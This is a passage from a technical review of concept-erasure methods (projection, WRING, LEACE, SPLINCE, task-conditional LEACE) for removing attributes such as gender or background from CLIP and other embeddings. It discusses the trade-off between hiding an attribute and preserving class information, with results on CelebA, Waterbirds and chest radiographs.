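Removing Pv does change the order. Suppose image A scores 0.20 from the part of the query that the edit keeps and nothing from the part it removes, while image B scores 0.16 from the kept part and 0.06 from the removed part. B ranks above A before the edit, with 0.22 against 0.20, but below A afterwards, with or without the division by 0.8.

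The factor also applies to rankings, but less directly. If images varied equally in all directions, the correlation between an image's score and its position along the breed direction would equal the cosine between that direction and the query. Projecting out a perpendicular background component of 0.6 would raise this correlation by 25%, because the background would no longer affect the order. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the effect could be larger or smaller. For instance, if the images hardly differed along the removed component, removing it would hardly change the ranking.

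### WRING's rotation

Instead of deleting Pv, WRING turns it towards a direction that favours none of the groups:

v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w

Here w is a vector of length 1 in the removed subspace that has the same cosine with every group direction. If the columns of A are the group directions scaled to length 1, then the entries of Aᵀw must be equal. Since w lies in the span of these columns, w = Aα for some α. Solving AᵀAα = **1**, where **1** is a column of ones, gives w ∝ A(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**.

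Suppose a query has components of 0.6 along "indoors", 0 along "outdoors" and 0.8 along everything else, and the three are perpendicular. Projection leaves (0, 0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 0, 1) after rescaling. WRING gives (0.42, 0.42, 0.8), which already has length 1. WRING therefore makes the query equally similar to both backgrounds without changing its similarity to anything perpendicular to them.

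With two groups, w is proportional to c₁ + c₂, the sum of the two group directions. Suppose Pv has a component of 0.3 along this sum and 0.1 along the difference c₁ − c₂. WRING leaves √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316 along the sum and nothing along the difference. An ordinary projection that removed only the difference would leave 0.3 along the sum, which is almost the same. The main difference between WRING and the projection it is compared with may therefore be that WRING keeps what the groups have in common, rather than that it rotates. BendVLM's second step would be a good control because it removes only the difference between two image averages, but Gerych and colleagues do not list it among the methods they compare.

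### Results on faces and dogs

Gerych and colleagues tested three versions of CLIP on FairFace, CelebA and Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with labelled breeds and backgrounds. In each test they removed one attribute from queries such as "attractive" or "protecting a child", then checked a second attribute they had not removed. CelebA has no race labels, so they used CLIP's predictions of race.

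They measure bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. If women make up 50% of the people in a dataset but 60% of those in the top results, the gap is 10 points. For the second attribute, they report the absolute change in this gap, which treats a fall from 10 points to 8 the same as a rise from 10 to 12. Random variation between samples also adds to the absolute change, so it measures disturbance rather than harm.

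The next table shows averages over the 18 combinations of model, query list and target attribute reported for each dataset, with directions computed from labelled images. The figures appear to be percentage points. SFID is the method that replaces single coordinates.

| | FairFace | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for the removed attribute, unedited | 8.1 | 13.9 | 22.6 |
| After projection | 2.2 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
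| After SFID | 7.4 | 12.6 | 22.8 |
| After WRING | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Absolute change for the other attribute, projection | 1.9 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Absolute change, SFID | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Absolute change, WRING | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

WRING reduced the target bias about as much as projection did and disturbed the other attribute less in 51 of the 54 combinations. On CelebA, removing race by projection changed the gender gap by 12.9 points on average, while removing gender changed the race gap by 2.0 points.

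Gerych and colleagues also report signed changes, which separate increases from decreases. Each cell below gives the gap for the removed attribute in points, with the average percentage change for the other attribute in brackets.

| Edit | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| Projection, text directions | 15.0 (−0.6%) | 16.1 (−0.3%) | 16.2 (+0.6%) |
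| WRING, text directions | 15.2 (−0.8%) | 15.8 (+1.0%) | 15.3 (+0.3%) |
| Projection, image directions | 4.8 (+26.7%) | 4.7 (+20.8%) | 4.0 (+5.3%) |
| WRING, image directions | 4.8 (+0.4%) | 4.5 (−1.5%) | 4.4 (+1.6%) |

Projection along image directions increased the other bias on average, so the finding is not an artifact of using the absolute value. The effect is clearest for ViT-L/14. For the LAION model, the increase was 5.3% with a spread of 16.4, so some biases must have fallen.

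Projecting out text-defined directions, by contrast, changed the other attribute by 1% or less on average. It also had little effect on the targeted attribute, whose bias rose in two of the three models. Gerych and colleagues built each text direction by subtracting neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a person", from prompts that name the group, which removes most of the shared content. Each image direction is an average of whole image embeddings. In one of their two descriptions, it averages the 100 images of a group that are most similar to the query. Projecting out such averages would delete much of the query's content, along with gender or race. This could explain the damage from image directions even if projection does not generally amplify other biases. Projecting out only a difference between image averages would test this explanation.

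### Accuracy for hair colour and clothes

In a separate test, Gerych and colleagues removed gender and then classified hair colour in CelebA. They computed worst-group accuracy four times, grouping the photographs by gender, then age, skin tone and nose shape. FairerCLIP, which learns nonlinear functions from training images, appears for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
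|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.78 | 87.42 | 86.36 | 85.88 |
| Projection | 78.89 | 85.14 | 85.30 | 84.55 |
| WRING | 80.56 | 85.59 | 85.00 | 85.22 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.78 | 82.66 | 83.33 | 84.21 |

Every method helped the worst gender group and hurt the worst group for each of the other attributes. FairerCLIP had the largest gain and the largest losses. It increased the accuracy gap for age from 1.57 to 13.49 points, compared with 5.05 for projection and 4.07 for WRING.

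WRING's advantage over projection is small here. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, and the first three gender figures correspond to 131, 142 and 145 correct answers out of 180. The two edits therefore differ by three photographs. For skin tone, WRING did slightly worse than projection, and its accuracy gap was larger, at 8.88 points compared with 6.36.

On the fashion images, Gerych and colleagues removed colour, season or gender and then searched for tops and for trousers, skirts and other "bottomwear". WRING changed accuracy sharply in some of these tests, although they conclude that it consistently maintains accuracy. With the LAION model and image directions, removing colour lowered accuracy for tops from 81.3% to 63.2% under WRING and to 77.1% under projection. With ViT-B/32 and text directions, removing season with WRING lowered accuracy for tops from 43.8% to 14.1% and raised it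 for bottomwear from 25.7% to 46.0%. Projection also changed accuracy sharply when it removed gender from ViT-B/32 along image directions, raising it to 85.9% for tops and lowering it to 11.3% for bottomwear.

### ImageNet and caption search

The classes in ImageNet are mostly animals and objects, so removing gender or age should hardly affect them. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, tested this with three methods: the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues, which edits only text; CLIP-clip, which deletes the coordinates that share the most information with gender labels; and a method of their own. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, after gender removal. The two methods that need labels used FairFace.

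| Encoder | Unedited | Calibrated projection | CLIP-clip | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 62.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 77.7 |

The calibrated projection lost between 0.4 and 3.2 points, and between 0.8 and 2.3 points when it removed age. Despite these losses, it did not always reduce bias. With ViT-B/16, gender skew fell from 0.218 to 0.161 on FairFace but rose from 0.114 to 0.179 on UTKFace, another face dataset.

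Search accuracy on Flickr photographs changed less. With ViT-B/16, the share of images for which a correct caption appeared in the top five fell from 96.4% to 94.3%, while the share of captions for which the correct image appeared in the top five rose from 85.5% to 86.1%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to mismatched editing of images and text. In their tests, CLIP's image embeddings associate men with careers, while its text embeddings show stronger biases about race and about gender and science. Their method therefore trains a small module that estimates the bias in each kind of embedding, makes the two estimates similar and subtracts them from the embeddings. It lost less than one point on ImageNet in every gender and age test, but image search with ViT-B/16 fell by 1.2 points after gender removal and 1.5 after age removal.

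The mismatch explanation has weak support. Training the module for gender without the step that aligns the two estimates gave an ImageNet accuracy of 67.8% instead of 68.1%. With a plain projection, editing the text, the images or both gives the same scores before rescaling, so leaving the images unedited can't by itself cause a loss. The loss more likely comes from what the projection deletes from the class prompts. Each of the 1,000 prompt embeddings loses a different share of its length, so rescaling amplifies each by a different factor, which favours some classes over others.

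### How much depends on which directions are deleted

An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023), found much larger losses from deleting coordinates. It applied CLIP-clip to ViT-B/16 and kept 400 or 256 of the 512 coordinates. ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.8% to 55.4% with 400 coordinates and 40.3% with 256. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.1% and 76.6% on Food-101, a dataset of dishes, and from 65.6% to 59.7% and 50.2% on a dataset of car models. The share of Flickr captions for which the correct image ranked first fell from 32% to 23% and 15%.

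Ali and colleagues also tested fair PCA, a linear method fitted to labels. It has the same condition as LEACE, so it has to remove only one direction for gender. Accuracy was still 63.8% on ImageNet, and it was 87.1% on Food-101 and 65.3% on cars. Fair PCA did equally well on ImageNet with gender labels predicted by CLIP. The share of Flickr queries that ranked a correct match first fell to 29%, but many captions mention a person's gender, so an edit that removes gender should lose some matches.

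The contrast between the two methods shows that reducing gender information does not have to harm object recognition. Ali and colleagues did not delete random coordinates for comparison, so it is unclear how much of CLIP-clip's loss comes from the choice of coordinates and how much from the number deleted.

In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) did compare their results with deleting random directions, though for a different kind of deletion. They averaged the covariance matrices of image and text embeddings and found the directions in which the embeddings vary least, each with less than about 0.025% of the total variance. They projected out these "noise" directions, then separately projected out the same number of random directions, repeating the random deletion 500 times. The table gives top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the percentage of images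 for which the correct class is among the five best matches. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are models similar to CLIP.

| Model | Directions removed | Unedited | Without noise directions | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21 of 512 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 118 of 768 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
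| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.2 |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

Deleting a fifth of CLIP ViT-L/14's dimensions at random lowered performance by only 1.9 points, so losing a few arbitrary directions is nearly harmless for this task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the calibrated gender projection lowered ViT-B/16's top-5 accuracy by 2.5 points, about four times the drop from deleting 21 random directions. The direction counts aren't strictly comparable, because calibration also shrinks the differences between many pairs of prompts. Still, text-defined directions seem to carry much more class information than random ones.

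The noise directions are unlikely to contain spurious attributes that often change zero-shot decisions, because such attributes must make the scores vary noticeably and these directions add very little variation. A trained probe might still detect an attribute in them, but Grzywaczewski and colleagues tested only zero-shot accuracy and similarity.

They also found that images and their captions became slightly more similar after the noise removal, by 0.0009 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and by up to 0.016 for the SigLIP models. Part of the increase probably comes from the amplification factor again, because deleting a component that contributes nothing to the dot product shortens both vectors and so raises their cosine.

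### A limit on how far an embedding may move

Lian and colleagues try to limit the damage by projecting only partway. For a unit-length embedding, let a be the length of its component in the attribute subspace and b the length of the rest, so that a² + b² = 1. After a full projection and rescaling, the embedding's cosine with the original is b, a loss of 1 − b. Their formula chooses a point where the fraction of a that remains equals the fraction of the loss 1 − b that is still incurred.

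For a = 0.6, the full projection has a loss of 0.20. The formula reduces the loss to 0.08 but leaves an attribute component of 0.24, or 40% of the original. For smaller components, the remaining share approaches 38% but never falls below it. Because the method leaves this much of the attribute in place by design, it offers little protection against leakage. A new probe can compensate for the smaller component by giving it a larger weight.

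Lian and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the similarity between an image and a text can change when the method edits both. The change is at most √(2 × image loss) + √(2 × text loss). With a = 0.6 for both, this allows a change of up to 0.80. Even with a = 0.1, it allows up to 0.12, which is about half of the typical cosine of 0.25 between a photograph and its correct label. An edit could stay within the limit and still change many predictions. They acknowledge that the guarantee is geometric and does not directly cover scores such as accuracy or recall.

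The measured losses were much smaller than the limit permits. With ViT-L/14, the correct Flickr image ranked in the top five for 91.0% of captions before editing, 84.4% after the plain projection, 85.3% after the calibrated projection and 90.4% after the closed-form method. On COCO, another set of captioned photographs, the figures were 83.8%, 74.5%, 75.2% and 81.1%, in the same order. For hair colour in CelebA, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54.0 before editing, 49.3 after the plain projection and 56.5 after the closed-form method.

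Gender skew on Flickr also fell, from 0.203 before editing to 0.141 with the plain projection and 0.118 with the closed-form method. When prompts named a gender, 75.4% of an image generator's images matched the request without editing, 74.6% with the closed-form method and only 53.4% with the plain projection.

The closed-form method's advantage could come from stopping before the attribute is gone, from building the subspace from differences between prompts instead of whole prompts, or from both. Lian and colleagues varied the prompts, the language model and the choice of which embeddings to edit, but they did not report a comparison with a full projection along the same differences. The size of the damage from the older methods is also uncertain. For ViT-L/14 and gender, Zhang and colleagues found no loss in image search on Flickr after the calibrated projection, while Lian and colleagues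 found a loss of 5.7 points.

### LEACE on unrelated text benchmarks

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Medium Is Not the Message* whether an eraser fitted for one purpose harms unrelated tasks. They used LEACE to remove a document's source or language from text embeddings, not CLIP embeddings. Erasure produced large gains on the tasks it was meant to improve. After they removed language from the embeddings of Swiss court case summaries, the embedding model E5-base ranked German and French versions of the same case as the top match 74.8% of the time, up from 17.8%.

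They then applied two erasers to 16 other benchmarks, which covered legal search, news search and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. One eraser was fitted to congressional bills and newspaper articles, and the other to two sources of Supreme Court summaries. With two embedding models, this gave 64 comparisons. No score fell by more than 0.009 on scales where 1 is perfect. A few benchmarks could not have shown much damage because their scores were near zero from the start.

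This is good evidence that removing one well-chosen direction can leave unrelated tasks almost intact, and it agrees with the fair PCA results for CLIP. It is weaker evidence about the effect on a second bias in the same data. Fan and colleagues explain erasure by modelling an embedding as a sum of content, the labelled attribute, unlabelled attributes and noise. LEACE removes the labelled attribute but also changes the geometry of the rest, and they note that the effect on bias from the unlabelled attributes is unclear.

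Like LEACE, removing the first principal component (the direction in which the fitting data varies most) deletes a single direction, but it sharply lowered scores on all the legal search benchmarks.

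## Whether an attribute correlated with the class can be removed without harming the class

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water, so an embedding that identifies the bird also contains a lot of information about the background. If removing a background direction harms the bird classifier, the direction may have been badly chosen, in which case a better one would fix the problem. Alternatively, the correlation itself may make the harm unavoidable, whichever direction is removed. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* warns that projection can remove class information when class and attribute are entangled, but it doesn't separate these two causes.

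*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when an attribute is correlated with the class, hiding the attribute across the whole dataset conflicts with preserving the class, whatever eraser is used. An eraser that hides the attribute only among images of the same class avoids this conflict. The experiments use directions fitted to labelled images rather than defined by text, and the CLIP features come from before the linear map into the joint space.

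### What the class label reveals by itself

Imputation here means guessing the background from the class label alone. Its accuracy depends on the association β, which is the share of waterbirds among water images minus their share among land images. The highest AUROC that imputation can reach for the background is ½ + |β|/2, where AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random water image above a random land image. This limit is 0.92 for the Waterbirds training set, where β is about 0.84, and 0.5 for the balanced test set, where β is 0.

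Conditional leakage is what the embedding adds to this. He and colleagues measure it by computing the AUROC separately within each class and averaging the results, giving more weight to classes with more water-land pairs.

An embedding's overall leakage about the background can differ completely from its leakage conditional on the type of bird. An embedding that encodes only the type of bird would give an AUROC of 0.92 for the background on the training set, but it would have no conditional leakage. On a balanced dataset, an embedding that encodes only whether the bird matches its background reveals nothing about the background by itself, because half of the matches are over water and half over land. Combined with the type of bird, it determines the background exactly.

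### Why overall and within-class guardedness conflict

Linear guardedness can hold overall, so that water and land images have the same mean, or within each class, so that the means match among waterbirds alone and among landbirds alone. The proof that a useful embedding cannot have both properties takes four steps:

1. Assume guardedness within each class. Waterbirds then have the same mean embedding m₁ over water and over land, and landbirds have the same mean m₀.
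2. Let π₁ be the share of waterbirds among water images and π₀ their share among land images. The mean of the water images is π₁m₁ + (1 − π₁)m₀, and the mean of the land images is π₀m₁ + (1 − π₀)m₀.
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀), which is β(m₁ − m₀).
4. Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, m₁ must equal m₀. The two classes then have the same mean, and by LEACE's theorem no linear predictor of the class beats a constant guess.

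An embedding that keeps a linear class signal therefore lacks one kind of guardedness. The proof does not depend on how the direction was chosen, so choosing a better one would not change this result.

A similar conflict arises for nonlinear erasers such as Obliviator and LEOPARD, which are designed to make embeddings independent of the removed attribute. If an edited embedding is completely independent of the background, any score computed from it that carries class information must depend on the background within at least one class. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator did less damage on embeddings that separate concepts better. Better separation cannot remove this part of the damage, because it comes from the association between class and background in the data rather than from the encoder.

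### The conflict in two coordinates

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The background coordinate is 10 for water and 0 for land, and the bird coordinate is 2 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. Both have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Water and land images are equally common. Waterbirds appear in 75% of water images and landbirds in 75% of land images, so β = 0.5.

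The bird coordinate averages 1.5 across water images and 0.5 across land images. The mean difference between the two groups is (10, 1), although the background affects only the first coordinate. The 1 in the second coordinate is the class difference of 2 multiplied by β. RoboShot's example has a similar tilt caused by an imprecise prompt, but here the direction is exact and the tilt comes from skewed data.

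LEACE maps (10, 1) to zero. In two dimensions, the only information left about an image is then its bird coordinate minus a tenth of its background coordinate, which averages:

- 2 for waterbirds on land
- 1 for waterbirds on water
- 0 for landbirds on land
- −1 for landbirds on water

Water images and land images both average 0.5 on this scale, so overall guardedness holds. But within each class, land images score 1 higher than water images, and a linear probe given the bird class can predict the background with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing only the background coordinate would have eliminated conditional leakage and left the bird coordinate unchanged, but the overall means of water and land images would still have differed by 1.

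The next table gives the approximate per-group accuracy of a linear classifier trained on this skewed data after each edit.

| Group (share of images) | Unedited | After LEACE | Background coordinate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (37.5%) | 94% | 69% | 84% |
| Landbird on land (37.5%) | 94% | 69% | 84% |
| Waterbird on land (12.5%) | 67% | 93% | 84% |
| Landbird on water (12.5%) | 67% | 93% | 84% |

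The unedited classifier uses the background as a shortcut and does badly on the rare groups. LEACE overcorrects, so the common groups end up with the lowest accuracy, and worst-group accuracy hardly improves. Removing the background coordinate alone raises worst-group accuracy to 84%. Hiding the attribute within each class is therefore the better target for a user who wants a classifier that ignores the background.

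### Predicting the cost

He and colleagues express this overcorrection as a formula. For any linear class score, the class separation Δ is the distance between the mean scores of waterbirds and landbirds on the same background, in standard deviations. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC for separating waterbirds from landbirds on the same background is Φ(Δ/√2).

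Overall guardedness requires water and land images to have the same average score. Water images include more waterbirds, so their scores have to drop by βΔ relative to those of land images. That brings the waterbirds on water closer to the landbirds on land and moves the two unusual groups further apart:

AUROC for waterbirds on water against landbirds on land = Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

AUROC for waterbirds on land against landbirds on water = Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2)

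With Δ = 2 and β = 0.5, the AUROC is Φ(1.414) = 0.921 for pairs on the same background. It is Φ(0.707) = 0.760 for pairs that follow the association and Φ(2.121) = 0.983 for pairs that reverse it.

The loss outweighs the gain because pairs that follow the association are more common. In the two-coordinate example, they make up 56% of all waterbird-landbird pairs, while the reverse pairs make up 6%. Overall AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.835. If the association were as strong as in the Waterbirds training set, about 0.84, AUROC on the common pairs would drop to 0.59, barely above chance.

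The formula assumes that the classes are equally separated on both backgrounds and that erasure changes only the offset. A more general version allows the separation to differ between backgrounds. A user can compute the prediction before erasing anything, from the share of each class and the AUROC within each background.

Removing the attribute harms linear classifiers, whereas a nonlinear one can recognise which background an image has and undo the shift. Zero-shot CLIP is linear, so it can't do this. If someone guards the image embeddings overall and doesn't rescale them afterwards, the scores from CLIP's class prompts must satisfy the same constraint.

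### 85 pairs of face attributes

To test this, He and colleagues used the CelebA face photographs, treating one labelled attribute as the class and another as the attribute to remove. They set aside 20% of the people for exploration, then fixed their hypotheses and 100 attribute pairs before using the remaining 80%. Of these, 85 pairs had enough photographs in all four combinations of the two attributes. The association between the paired attributes ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was highest for smiling and high cheekbones.

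The experiment used four image encoders: CLIP ViT-B/32, SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP, and DINOv2 and MAE, which were trained on images alone. LEACE was fitted on one set of people, and new probes were trained on a second set and tested on a third.

On the fitting data, a linear probe for the removed attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case, as LEACE guarantees. On new people, the linear probe reached 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. Probes that also received the class label had a conditional AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as conditional AUROC minus 0.5.

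The conflict between the two kinds of guardedness concerns linear probes and explains very little of this leakage. For CLIP, a linear probe given the class label reached only 0.579 after LEACE, and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations. Estimation error explains part of even this linear leakage, since the linear probe without class labels also beat chance on new people. The nonlinear leakage is much larger and is consistent with attributes surviving in nonlinear form. It would probably remain if class and attribute were unrelated.

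The SigLIP results are the most relevant to joint embeddings because SigLIP has no separate linear map into the joint space. The features He and colleagues used are the same vectors it compares with texts, before scaling to length 1. After LEACE, 95.5% of SigLIP's conditional leakage remained, compared with 96.3% of CLIP's. This suggests that nonlinear leakage also occurs in joint embeddings, though CLIP's own joint embeddings weren't tested here.

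Removing a correlated attribute reduced the class's AUROC only slightly on average. For linear probes, the loss from pairs of faces that differ in the removed attribute was 0.011 to 0.014 over all attribute pairs, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third. For neural networks, this loss was at most 0.0031, even in that third. The losses are small because most of the associations are weak. Even the strongest third has an average |β| of 0.226, far below the association in Waterbirds.

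Computed from the unedited embeddings, the formula predicted these losses with an average error of about 0.003 AUROC, compared with 0.014 for a regression that used only the strength of the association. This is good evidence that the loss comes from the offset that guardedness requires, at least for linear probes and binary attributes.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

In the second experiment, the attribute and the class are much more strongly associated. A pneumothorax is air around the lung that can make the lung collapse, and doctors often drain the air with a chest tube. A classifier can therefore use the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis. A hospital that shares image embeddings for diagnosis may also not want them to reveal past treatment.

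He and colleagues used 19,237 radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, with pneumothorax as the class and the presence of a tube as the attribute. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a pneumothorax. The association is about 0.77, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. Their main encoder was RAD-DINO, trained on chest radiographs without text.

The table gives AUROCs on new patients. This section later explains task-conditional LEACE, the remedy that He and colleagues propose.

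| | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax with tube against neither, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax without tube against neither, linear | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, better of two probes | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
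| Tube, within diagnoses, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, probe not told the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176. Before the edit, treated cases were easier to detect than untreated ones, which is consistent with the probe using the tube as a shortcut. Afterwards, they were much harder to detect, just as waterbirds on water became the worst group in the two-coordinate example. Comparisons between images that differ in tube status accounted for 0.128 of the loss, or about 73%. The formula, applied before erasure, gave an estimate of 0.146 for this part.

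Losing a shortcut doesn't explain all of the damage. When untreated cases were compared with images that show neither condition, the linear AUROC still fell from 0.886 to 0.808. Neither group has tubes, so this drop is collateral damage in the strict sense. The nonlinear probe's AUROC fell by only 0.021 overall, so most of the diagnostic information was still in the embeddings, in a form that a linear probe could not use.

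The tube also remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, so the embeddings still contain information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. A probe that was not given the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, but comparing these two figures does not show whether the embeddings add information to the diagnosis.

To measure how much leakage the conflict itself causes, He and colleagues refitted LEACE with the released embeddings included, which removes most of the estimation error. A linear probe given the diagnosis then had an AUROC of 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with one. So although the erasure greatly harms the linear diagnosis probe, the unavoidable linear leakage is small here, and most of the leakage is again nonlinear.

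The pattern was similar with DINOv2 and with BiomedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax AUROC by 0.169 and 0.170, respectively, and a neural network could still detect tubes among images with the same diagnosis at 0.723 and 0.731.

One existing method for medical embeddings made the leakage worse. It uses attribute labels to find the images with a tube, then subtracts from them the overall mean difference between images with and without one. That difference is partly due to the diagnosis, so the subtraction shifts patients with a tube away from patients who have the same diagnosis but no tube. With BiomedCLIP, a neural network's conditional AUROC for the tube rose from 0.803 to 0.946.

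### SPLINCE

One way to limit the damage is to use SPLINCE, an eraser that Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It achieves overall guardedness, preserves the covariance between embedding and class exactly, and changes the embeddings as little as these two conditions allow.

For two classes and a two-valued attribute, SPLINCE subtracts a multiple of the mean difference δ from each embedding, as LEACE does:

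r(x) = x − δ [a·(x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean embedding, and a is a vector of weights with a·δ = 1. SPLINCE adds the condition a·κ = 0, where κ is the difference between the class means, so the edit leaves κ unchanged. This is an oblique projection, because it measures the attribute along one direction and subtracts it along another. Both conditions can be met unless κ and δ are parallel.

In the two-coordinate example, the difference in means between backgrounds, δ, is (10, 1), and the difference between classes, κ, is (5, 2). LEACE reduces κ to about (−0.1, 1.5), while SPLINCE leaves it at (5, 2). Most of the difference that SPLINCE preserves is background, since waterbirds average 7.5 on the background coordinate and landbirds 2.5. That gap exists only because the data are skewed, so preserving the covariance with the class isn't the same as preserving information about birds.

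SPLINCE also gives no advantage to someone who trains a new linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, such a classifier makes the same predictions after either one. In the example, LEACE and SPLINCE leave the same single number about each image but place it along different axes, and the new classifier's weights compensate for the difference.

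The choice of eraser can matter if a penalty discourages large weights or if the classifier stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did less damage than other erasers on text benchmarks, including the biographies dataset. Their theorem implies that any advantage over an eraser that deletes the same directions must come from the penalty or the fixed classifier. On the chest radiographs, He and colleagues found that the AUROC of retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

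SPLINCE doesn't resolve the conflict either. It guarantees both overall guardedness and a linear class signal, so, by the proof above, it must leave linear leakage within at least one class whenever β isn't zero.

### Task-conditional LEACE

Task-conditional LEACE, from He and colleagues, instead computes the covariance between embedding and attribute separately within each class. It makes the smallest mean squared change that sets these covariances to zero. With two classes and a two-valued attribute, this removes at most two directions. In the two-coordinate example, both within-class differences are (10, 0), so the method removes only the background coordinate.

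A linear probe can still predict the attribute overall, to the extent that the class implies it. This is intentional, and preventing the attribute from being inferred from the class requires a different method. Like LEACE, the method doesn't stop nonlinear probes.

On the radiographs, task-conditional LEACE cut the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 without making tubes easier to detect within diagnoses (AUROC 0.767 against 0.771). Part of the improvement could come from the probe still using tubes as a shortcut. But the probe also improved from 0.808 to 0.854 on pairs of images without tubes, where the shortcut doesn't help. With the other two encoders, the loss fell by about as much, but the AUROC for detecting tubes within diagnoses rose by about 0.02.

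One of He and colleagues' preregistered hypotheses failed on CelebA. They had predicted that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the loss from pairs that differ in the removed attribute, averaged over all 85 attribute pairs. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the reduction was no longer significant at the 0.05 level after they corrected for testing twelve hypotheses (corrected p-values of 0.056 to 0.109). A flaw in their plan also left only 356 of 1,000 bootstrap resamples usable for this test.

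As the theory predicts, the results varied with the strength of the association, which the average does not show. In the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association, task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. The failed test is therefore a reason not to use the method for weakly associated attributes, but it provides little evidence about datasets like Waterbirds. A separate hypothesis, that conditional leakage would not noticeably increase, held for all four encoders.

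Rare groups are the bigger obstacle for such datasets. The eraser has to estimate the difference between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and the Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land. Assuming equal noise in 512 coordinates, as in the earlier calculation of LEACE's fitting error, the estimate would be off by about √(512/56) ≈ 3 standard deviations, which is as large as many real differences between groups. He and colleagues had this problem with images that show a tube but no pneumothorax. They had about 100 such images for fitting, and a linear probe detected tubes slightly better there after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE.

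*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target in a different way. It trains an image encoder for transmission over a noisy channel and fits one LEACE projector per class. It refits the projectors every five epochs so that the encoder cannot move the attribute into directions the projectors don't remove. The receiver predicts the class and applies the matching projector. Task-conditional LEACE applies one map to every image, so it doesn't need to predict the class.

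With smiling as the class and gender as the attribute, Eid and colleagues report that a nonlinear probe predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% possible from the smile label alone. They conclude that the embedding contains no more information about gender than the predicted smile does. But a probe given only the system's predicted smile reached 57.4%. Because the system computes this prediction from the embedding, a probe given the embedding could have done at least as well. The 54.8% must therefore understate the leakage, and the comparison cannot rule out conditional leakage.

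### What a user with only text could do

All of these erasers need attribute labels for the images. SPLINCE also needs class labels, and task-conditional LEACE needs both labels for the same images. A user with only text has neither, but the conflict between removing the attribute and preserving the class doesn't constrain them in the same way, because a text-defined direction doesn't depend on how often waterbirds appear over water in their images. The direction also has no sampling error from rare groups. Its errors come from the text encoder, which learned associations between birds and backgrounds from captions.

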